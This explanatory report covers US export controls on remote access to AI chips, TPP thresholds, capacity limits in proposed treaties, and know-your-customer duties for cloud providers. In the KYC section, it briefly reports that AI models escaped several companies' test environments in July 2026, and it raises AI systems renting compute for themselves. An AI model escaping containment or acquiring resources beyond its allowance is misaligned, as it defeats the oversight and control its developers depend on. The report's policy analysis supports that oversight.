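The next American capacity threshold came from export control. Companies headquartered in China already needed a US licence to receive advanced AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over the cloud was not an export, a position it repeated in 2014.

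ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, used such an arrangement. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British cloud company Nscale supplied the chips from a data centre in Norway. The contract was with ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

BIS closed much of the gap with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It has been in force since 19 November 2026 as part of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.24). Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The Federal Register text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses "super intelligence" where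 earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the government's term.

A supplier now needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the export-control measure of chip capacity. The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so Spring would count as Chinese despite its Singapore address. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by declining to ask who will use the chips.

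The licence covers the supply of the chips, and the rental contract itself is still not an export, which gets round the 2009 opinion. To stop a data centre from obtaining chips for a permitted purpose and then switching customers, the rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre starts giving listed companies access above the threshold after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, adds that this applies to people who had no part in the original sale. The rule also lacks the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

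The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", so an operator can't stay under the threshold just by using several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, which fits a good deal of ordinary cloud computing. A provider that rented 50 H100s to Chinese companies at each of 20 linked sites would have to count all 1,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

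Data centres that were already providing this much access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year. BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so an operator may dispute whether it ever needed permission. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the threshold could still change. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

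BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, so whether a data centre like the one in Norway needs a licence could depend on what its chips are doing. Somebody would have to check, which a capacity threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

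### From TPP to a number of chips

TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800. The official note on the measure, reprinted in Gomsa (2026), requires exporters to use the highest value if a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths. They must also use the chip's speed on "dense" data. Many AI chips run faster on "sparse" data because they can skip the zeros, and manufacturers often advertise that higher speed.

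Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. Using TPP therefore removes the ambiguity in the 2023 definition, under which the same cluster could have two capacities, one twice the other.

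Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, as the export regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile explain for licence applications. The new threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 by Nvidia's specification, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 or more B200s in Norway would have a combined TPP of at least 72 million, six times the threshold.

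At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/130 of the 2023 order's cluster threshold. At 8-bit precision, it is about 1/65 of the threshold, because TPP weights operations by bit length, while the order counted them all equally.

BIS also uses TPP to decide how to treat licence applications for China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets a threshold of 21,000 TPP per chip, together with a limit on memory bandwidth. An H100 is below that threshold and a B200 is above it. A per-chip limit restricts how powerful each chip can be but not how many a buyer can get, and enough weaker chips can make a powerful cluster. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 instead gave countries a total allocation of TPP, which approved licences would have used up, according to BIS guidance. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

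### Why the two American lines are so far apart

The executive order's cluster definition was meant to show officials where the next frontier models might come from. An owner that reported its cluster could keep using it. A high threshold suited that purpose. In 2023, hardly any cluster was close to 100,000 H100s, so officials would have had few reports to read and would have heard about the largest sites as companies planned them.

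The November rule is meant to keep computing power from particular customers. BIS wants to deny them enough capacity for "training or running" advanced models, which takes much less than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 13 months for 10²⁵, but they could perform the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into DeepSeek's R1 in about five months. A threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the 2023 level, would have let a Chinese company rent 130 times that capacity at one site without anyone needing a licence.

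The 760 chips could also serve such a model to many people. Chips often wait for data from memory when generating text, so this estimate assumes utilisation of only 10%. With 37 billion parameters active on each token, the chips would produce nearly 90 billion tokens a day, or nearly 90 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

The November threshold is lower than the executive order's but more permissive than the rest of export law. A Chinese company needs a licence to have even one advanced chip delivered. If it rents chips abroad, the supplier needs no licence under this rule until access at a data centre exceeds the equivalent of 760 H100s. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the aim as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, though the two still differ. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so it does not cap the total a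 customer can rent from unrelated providers.

For companies from countries that are not on the list, this threshold is irrelevant. A German firm could rent 100,000 H100s without triggering it.

### Limits in proposed international agreements

Some proposals for AI treaties go further than either American rule and would forbid clusters above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Three of them set capacity limits, and all three also limit training compute.

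The lowest threshold comes from Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft of an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would require monitoring of any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is two ordinary AI servers. At 40% utilisation, a group that stayed within this limit would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to monitor training runs, and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it forbids them.

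*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and ban clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. Both proposals also forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* permits would need about eight years for such a run, so in practice the capacity limit is the main barrier. The largest cluster under Aguirre's limits could complete the run in about 290 days, so his proposal depends more on the training ban.

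Capping a data centre's computing speed, as well as the total compute used in a training run, gives inspectors time to detect a forbidden run. They have many chances to notice a run that would take the fastest legal cluster years, whereas one that takes a month may finish before they notice it.

The table puts the limits in order of size. It uses the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation.

| Rule or proposal | Capacity limit | H100s | What happens above it | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
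|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | Monitoring | About 500 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | Licence | 79 years |
| US rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | Export licence, if listed companies have the access | Over 10 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | Licence | 8 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | Ban | 290 days |
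| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | Report to the government | 29 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | Ban | 29 days |

American owners had to report clusters that reached 10²⁰ operations per second, and Aguirre would ban clusters above the same threshold. Companies have already passed it. Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI agreed to rent to Anthropic, has about three times that capacity.

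A treaty also has to deal with undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually pick out a facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws around 10 megawatts, because its cooling equipment looks odd on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In the one satellite study they rely on, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

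The sample is small, and as they note, intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The result also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Still, only the two highest figures in the table, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, are within the range where looking for buildings is promising.

Enforcing lower limits depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards, or on suppliers and cloud companies checking their customers. Lower limits also cover far more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100s need. Most of the data centres above the lower limit probably do little AI work, but an inspector would have to confirm that.

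Better algorithms force the limits down because they allow smaller clusters to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden capacity. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the limits fall, but it doesn't become impossible in the same way.

### One site, many small customers

Suppose a cloud company owns a site with 100,000 H100s and rents 100 to each of 1,000 customers. None of the customers could train a frontier model, since 100 H100s would take 79 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

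Under the 2023 definition, the owner would have had to report the site anyway. This seems acceptable for a reporting rule, because the paperwork is light and the owner could later rent the whole site to a single developer, as xAI did. Aguirre's ban, however, would close a site that served 1,000 small businesses because of what a single large customer might have done with it. A rule based only on each customer's share would avoid this, but the regulator would then need the owner's rental records as well as its chip count.

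The November rule takes account of customers, but only those from listed countries. If ten of the 1,000 customers were Chinese, they would have 1,000 H100s between them, or 15.8 million TPP, which is about 1.6 million TPP each. The site would need a licence only if the threshold applies to their combined capacity rather than to each customer's share.

BIS's explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, and the two law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Counting customers together seems more natural for a rule that also adds up linked sites, and it would make the rule harder to evade by splitting one customer into several. But a small Chinese start-up could then lose access to its 100 chips because of who else rents at the same site. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on how the threshold aggregates access.

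### A cluster that keeps growing

Most clusters keep growing after they open. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in late September that the company was heading for a total of 1.44 million. If it kept to that schedule, it would add more chips in about three months than six clusters of the size in the 2023 definition would contain. A regulator who relied on quarterly reports of existing hardware could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips by the time the next report arrived. The 2024 proposal addressed this by asking owners for their plans six months ahead. Owners have these plans because they must order chips and arrange power long before they switch anything on.

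Growth is more awkward when crossing the threshold requires permission. For example, a data centre might provide Chinese companies with 700 H100s, which total a little over 11 million TPP. If it buys 100 more for the same customers, it passes the 12 million threshold. The supplier of the new chips then needs a licence if it knows about the customers, and the rule probably also covers the 700 older chips because of its provision on changes of use. An operator would be wise to apply before it reaches the threshold, although a capacity rule doesn't give its chip supplier a way to find out how close the operator is.

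Any fixed limit on capacity becomes stricter with each generation of hardware, in the sense that fewer chips are needed to reach it. An operator that replaced 400 H100s with 400 B200s would raise its total from about 6.3 million to 14.4 million TPP. About 44,000 B200s would meet the 2023 definition, compared with 100,000 H100s.

A shortage of power and cooling at individual sites is leading companies to connect data centres in different regions into single clusters, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). The 2023 definition counted only machines in one data centre, so it would have treated such a cluster as several smaller ones, some of which might have fallen below the threshold. The November rule's provision on linked data centres is a clear improvement, although it also covers some ordinary cloud services that never combine their machines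 on a single job.

### A supercomputer for weather forecasts

Suppose a national weather service has a supercomputer with 2,000 H100s. Traditional weather models mostly use 64-bit or 32-bit numbers, for which the H100 is much slower. At 64 bits, it performs at most about 67 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of about 4,300 per chip. But TPP is the highest value at any bit length, so the whole machine counts as nearly 32 million TPP, even if nobody uses the low-precision speed that makes it good at AI.

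An older US export control, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for certain goods that the exporter knows are for a supercomputer in a listed country. The regulations define a supercomputer as a machine that reaches 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. This definition fits scientific supercomputers well but is a poor fit for AI data centres, which perform most of their work at 16 bits or fewer and can cover many acres.

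The weather service would have had nothing to report under the 2023 order, because 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is only a fiftieth of the order's threshold for clusters. The November rule would not affect the service either, unless it gave companies from listed countries access to enough of the machine. Using the machine for forecasting would not then exempt the service, since the exemption is for recommender systems, and it would have to make its case in a licence application. All three treaty proposals would subject the machine to monitoring or licensing.

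A treaty could exempt weather forecasting, but if it exempted every machine that its owner called a weather computer, it would exempt some that could train a strong reasoning model in a few months. For example, 2,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the estimated total for DeepSeek's R1.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. Combining power data with other signals, such as network traffic and memory use, works better. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers tested them with cooperative operators, not against someone disguising the work.

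A weather service has little reason to disguise anything, so the practical answer is probably to register its computer, accept a declaration of what it does and keep the right to inspect it. The forecasters would have some paperwork to do, but they could keep the computer, which a ban with no such procedure would not allow.

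## Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

A government can register and inspect one weather service's computer, but doing the same for every large data centre would take many inspectors. At many of these sites, a cloud company already knows who is using the chips because it bills them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. Providers would check their customers and, if necessary, cut off those who break the rules.

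Governments already use private companies as record keepers and enforcers. Airlines verify passengers' identities, keep records on them and refuse to let some of them board. The closest model for cloud companies is banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and later laws, banks must identify their customers and the owners of corporate customers, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

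The banking rules took years to have much effect. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting and evasion by customers both rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split large sums into smaller ones, and Congress eventually made the splitting itself a crime.

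Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. Checks on compute customers should cost far less, because only a few companies can host a frontier training run. But a compute law with weak penalties would probably be ignored at first too, and any public threshold would give some customers a reason to split their orders to stay below it.

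### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud companies in AI oversight: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The companies already do much of the securing and record keeping for their own reasons.

As securers, cloud providers protect their machines and what is on them, above all the model's weights. They already guard their buildings, update firmware and keep customers' jobs separate. Heim and colleagues think these measures are adequate against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against government-backed hackers. They suggest stricter standards for sites that can train frontier models, much as the US has special rules for data centres that hold health or defence data. Providers can't secure the weights alone, because developers decide which of their own staff can access them.

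As a record keeper, a cloud company records who rented which chips and for how long. Billing already requires this, so the law would add a duty to keep the records for a set period and hand them over under defined conditions. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators broad usage figures on request and keeping the details confidential unless they are needed for an investigation or a court case. After an incident, the records could help investigators trace a harmful model to the company that trained it.

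Tracing who uses restricted chips through the cloud can currently depend on luck. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon's billing system presumably recorded the usage, though not necessarily the real user, but no rule required anyone to check those records.

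A verifier has to check customers' claims as well as store information. If a developer told its provider that it was training several small models, none large enough to report, the provider would compare this claim with how the cluster was actually running. It would ask for an explanation if the two didn't match, and refer the case to a regulator if the explanation was poor. Heim and colleagues think spot checks would be enough for less risky customers, while the riskiest might need continuous monitoring.

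As an enforcer, a cloud company can refuse a customer, slow its work or cut off its access. For example, it could withhold a very large cluster until the developer proves it has reported the planned run to the government. Closing an account is technically easy, and providers do it routinely. Stopping one model while the customer's other work continues is much harder, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues judged it impossible without looking at the customer's code or data.

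The larger gap is legal. Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later, and the powers they did find did not cover domestic developers. They call for formal rules on when a developer loses access, an established channel between providers and regulators, and a way to appeal. Appeals matter because mistakenly cutting off a developer with 29,000 H100s would waste about $1.4 million a day in idle chips, at $2 an hour per chip.

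### The know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim describe the record-keeping and verifying roles in the most detail. Their scheme would require cloud providers to verify and record the identity of any customer whose use of the provider's AI chips was going to pass a set number of FLOP. Banks call this a know-your-customer (KYC) check. In 2023 they suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, and reviewing the figure regularly.

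The provider would collect proof that the company exists and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it, and record their nationalities, home addresses and identity document numbers. The customer would say in general terms what it wanted the compute for and whether it planned to sublet any. The provider would then check the answers against government registries.

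The provider would keep most of this information. It would report a customer to a new unit in the US Commerce Department only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile might cover companies that are on sanctions lists, have close ties to a country of concern, get funding from an unclear source, or request far more compute than today's best models need. The unit could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and could fine providers that ignored their duties.

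Egan and Heim prefer this to banning Chinese companies from American clouds. A provider can end a rental at any time and knows how much computing power each customer uses, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip. They also point out that checking that customers are real legal entities would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines for itself. That worry was remote in 2023 but is less so now that AI models have escaped from several companies' test environments, in July 2026.

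### One large order

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a start-up asks a cloud company for 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

1. The provider works out that the order, at about 70 million chip-hours, reaches the threshold, so the start-up needs a full check before it gets access. The start-up has to negotiate an order this large with the sales team anyway.
2. The start-up sends its incorporation papers and the details of its directors and owners. If a holding company owns 30% of it, the provider has to find out who is behind the holding company.
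3. The start-up states that it will train a language model and will not sublet the chips.
4. The provider compares all this with the high-risk profile. If there is a match, it reports the start-up to the Commerce Department, and it withholds the chips if export law forbids the sale. Otherwise it files the record and starts the service.
5. During the rental, the provider watches for changes. A request for another 10,000 chips would reopen the check, and so would usage that no longer fitted the stated purpose.

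If the start-up is an ordinary American company, the government may never hear about the order. It would learn of the training run only through a separate rule, such as the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order. The KYC scheme would let officials check such a report against a provider's records, but it would not replace the report.

For customers who don't know in advance how much compute they will use, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that kept renting 10,000 H100s would trigger the first warning after about 145 days and the second after about 231, and would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on day 290. If it had not passed the check by then, the provider would cut it off. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much.

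Reported rentals suggest that some cloud customers have access to enough chips to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within two years. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two Chinese customers. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months at 40% utilisation. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If those were B200s, they would need a year and a half to perform the same amount of computation.

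Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too reassuring, because at the same utilisation, INF Tech's 2,300 B200s would take about three weeks to perform as much computation as DeepSeek used to train R1. Tencent would quickly reach a KYC threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but INF Tech would have plenty of time to train a strong model before triggering a check.

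In one way, though, a customer's running total of compute is a better measure than the compute used for a single model, because it includes failed runs and experiments. Egan and Heim say these can bring a developer's total to two to four times that of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days, even though most of the company's 2026 models took less compute than that to train.

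The disadvantage is that a company that only runs finished models for the public can also exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim excluded inference from their scheme, so a provider would need a way to tell whether a customer was training a model or running one.

### What a provider knows about its customers

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what they collect. The table summarises the results and adds prompts and answers to the last row.

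| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | The likely kind of job | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
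| Activity inside each chip and its memory | Some providers do | The kind of job and the compute used, more precisely | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code, training data, prompts and answers | Not normally | What the job actually is | Does not arise |

The record in the second row is the most useful for a threshold because the provider makes it and customers can hardly alter it. A provider can estimate the customer's true compute more accurately from counters inside the chips or from the flow of data through memory, but even these measurements include work unrelated to the model.

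Every provider has to use the same method to convert chip-hours into operations. The start-up's order comes to 10²⁶ FLOP at an assumed 40% utilisation, but a provider that counted at peak speed would record 2.5 × 10²⁶. Egan and Heim say that providers can make this conversion, but their paper does not specify a rate, so a regulator would have to set one.

Providers stay out of the last row mainly because of their contracts and policies. Tan notes that they generally say they don't monitor customers' work, though they are technically able to. Some now sell "confidential computing", which uses the trusted execution environments described earlier to remove that ability. Heim and colleagues hoped that customers could also use these environments to prove a single fact, such as which safety test they ran, but found that nobody had fully tested the idea in commercial conditions.

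### Telling training from inference

The order itself is often the best clue that a customer is planning a large training run, which is more likely if the order is for tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to keep the chips steadily busy, send data between them in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A cluster that serves the public exchanges more because it has to receive requests and return answers all day.

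Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Classifiers trained on a 2022 MIT dataset, which records the activity of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, sorted AI jobs across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for various kinds of heavy computing, in some cases from power use alone. These results are encouraging for a method that reads no customer data, but sorting jobs by kind of model is a different task from separating training from inference.

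Heim and colleagues also caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial cloud has. The evidence has not improved much since then, because the tests in Ansari's 2026 review of hardware monitoring also relied on cooperative operators.

An error rate of 5% is high if a flag goes straight to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs. A classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of the runs and also flag about 50 other jobs. A few employees could work through that list by phoning the customers, unlike the million false alarms in the earlier example of filtering inference calls. Heim and colleagues recommend something similar, with providers asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking the declarations automatically and following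 up the doubtful cases.

Changes in how developers train models have probably made workloads harder to classify. A cluster running reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, as a cluster serving users does. A provider could still notice that little of this text leaves the data centre, but that clue is weaker when the model uses the open web during training or when a developer spreads one run over several sites.

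Heim and colleagues expected the patterns to shift as algorithms and hardware changed, and said providers would have to keep updating their classifiers. A classifier trained on jobs from 2022 could easily misclassify a reasoning model's training as ordinary inference. For now, a classifier's result is a good reason to ask a customer questions, but it is too unreliable to justify shutting down the customer's cluster.

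### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

The US government came closest to a general KYC rule in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) drew on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. Its provisions on large training runs came from President Biden's executive order on AI.

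Under the proposal, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who used the service for large AI training. The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the trade's name for renting out computing hardware.)

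The identity checks were much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme in that they covered every foreign customer, including someone renting a single small server, but narrower in that they left out American customers. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal defined the covered services incoherently and gave too little guidance on what an acceptable check would be. It also argued that the government had misunderstood which companies hold customer information.

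The proposal never became a binding rule. The comment period closed in April 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop* found that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government.

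Even if it had been in force, the rule would have missed most of the rentals that now worry Congress. It would have covered the companies that supplied ByteDance in Norway, INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent in Japan only if they were American providers or resold an American provider's service.

### The condition in the January 2026 chip rule

A KYC requirement entered American law in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule made it easier to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for these exports, but now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

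Several of the conditions concern people who might use the chips remotely:

- The exporter must obtain the buyer's KYC procedures and send them to BIS. The procedures have to keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on US restricted lists.
- The exporter must list any intended cloud customers that are located in or controlled from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
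- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that it will not pass on weights trained on them to anyone outside the licence without BIS's permission.

As a result, a Chinese data centre that wants H200s has to describe how it checks its customers, while an American cloud company with far better chips has no such general duty. The condition is also difficult to enforce. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of what exporters certify, but the facts are in the buyer's records in China, and the buyer's government may not want the buyer to share them.

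### The bills in Congress

The November 2026 remote-access rule does not cover data centres in the US, and only Congress can readily change that. The reason, as Tan explains, is that a sale to a company operating inside the country is not an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of a controlled chip as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then require a licence for the rental, wherever the chips were, and punish providers that broke the rules. In practice, providers would need a know-your-customer (KYC) programme to know whether they could accept a customer. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By spring 2026, the House had passed a revised version and sent it to the Senate.

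In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. A voluntary system relies on companies to report their own paying customers, and the early history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that many would not.

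Neither bill appears to have become law. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies could still legally rent restricted chips inside the US in December 2026. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

American data centres supply a fairly small share of China's remote access to American AI chips. Rogelberg cites an estimate of about 13% from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group. ByteDance accounts for most of that. The centre expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. If American providers had to report such customers, the government would not need to rely on such a wide estimate.

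### When the provider has a stake in the customer

Cloud companies commonly own large shares of the AI developers they are supposed to watch, whereas banks seldom own large shares of their customers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three rent chips to those developers, and Google also trains its own frontier models. Heim and colleagues concede that such ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both sides gain when the developer moves quickly.

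Their answer is to regulate these providers more strictly, with outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences that a provider would lose if it filed false reports. They would also consider rules to keep the provider's cloud business independent of the developer, and antitrust action against the closest partnerships. These measures could work, but they require a capable regulator, and part of the reason for using providers was that the state would need less capacity of its own.

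A cloud provider can also have a conflict of interest because it competes with its customer. Since agreeing to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, xAI has been able to see how many chips a competing frontier developer is using and when. If xAI also had to judge whether Anthropic's work looked suspicious, Anthropic would have good reason to want someone else to decide. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting only raw usage records from such a provider and drawing its own conclusions.

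### Developers with their own chips

By Epoch AI's estimates, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the five leading developers' compute. These three companies mostly own their chips, so a law limited to cloud rentals would miss much of their compute.

Heim and colleagues count a company that supplies computing power only to itself as a compute provider. Under their approach, Meta's data centre division would keep the same records about Meta's AI researchers that Amazon keeps about Anthropic. Egan and Heim also favour covering in-house compute, though they say this would probably require a new executive order.

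This closes the gap in theory, but it relies on the company to report on itself, with no outside check. Training-compute thresholds have the same weakness. Records from the chips' manufacturer would help because they show how much hardware the company has, whoever operates it.

### Switching provider or country

A customer could try to avoid the checks by splitting its work among several providers, so that none of them sees all of it. Egan and Heim suggest letting providers compare customer lists, using cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common. They warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors and want the government to issue guidance. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track how fast a customer is computing as well as the total, because a customer who trains a model in stages, each with a different provider, still needs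 a large cluster at every stage.

Moving abroad is harder to prevent. Tencent, ByteDance and INF Tech all rented compute in third countries, and Rogelberg cites a forecast that Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. Egan and Heim's long-term answer, again drawn from banking, is a compute equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 countries founded the task force in 1989, and it sets common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. A similar body for compute could align the checks across countries, and the US could reserve its best chips for countries that joined.

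That threat matters while American companies design most of the best chips. Tan warns that strict checks could push data centres in Southeast Asia towards Chinese hardware and the standards that come with it. China now has few AI chips to spare for export, so the risk is more serious over five or ten years than over one or two.

Some customers may instead rent computing power in the US. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to do this, and BIS imposed such a restriction six months later. Renting in the US would defeat the purpose of the export controls, but it would also make it easier for the government to learn what those customers are doing. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided American data centres for that reason.

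### The law on customer data

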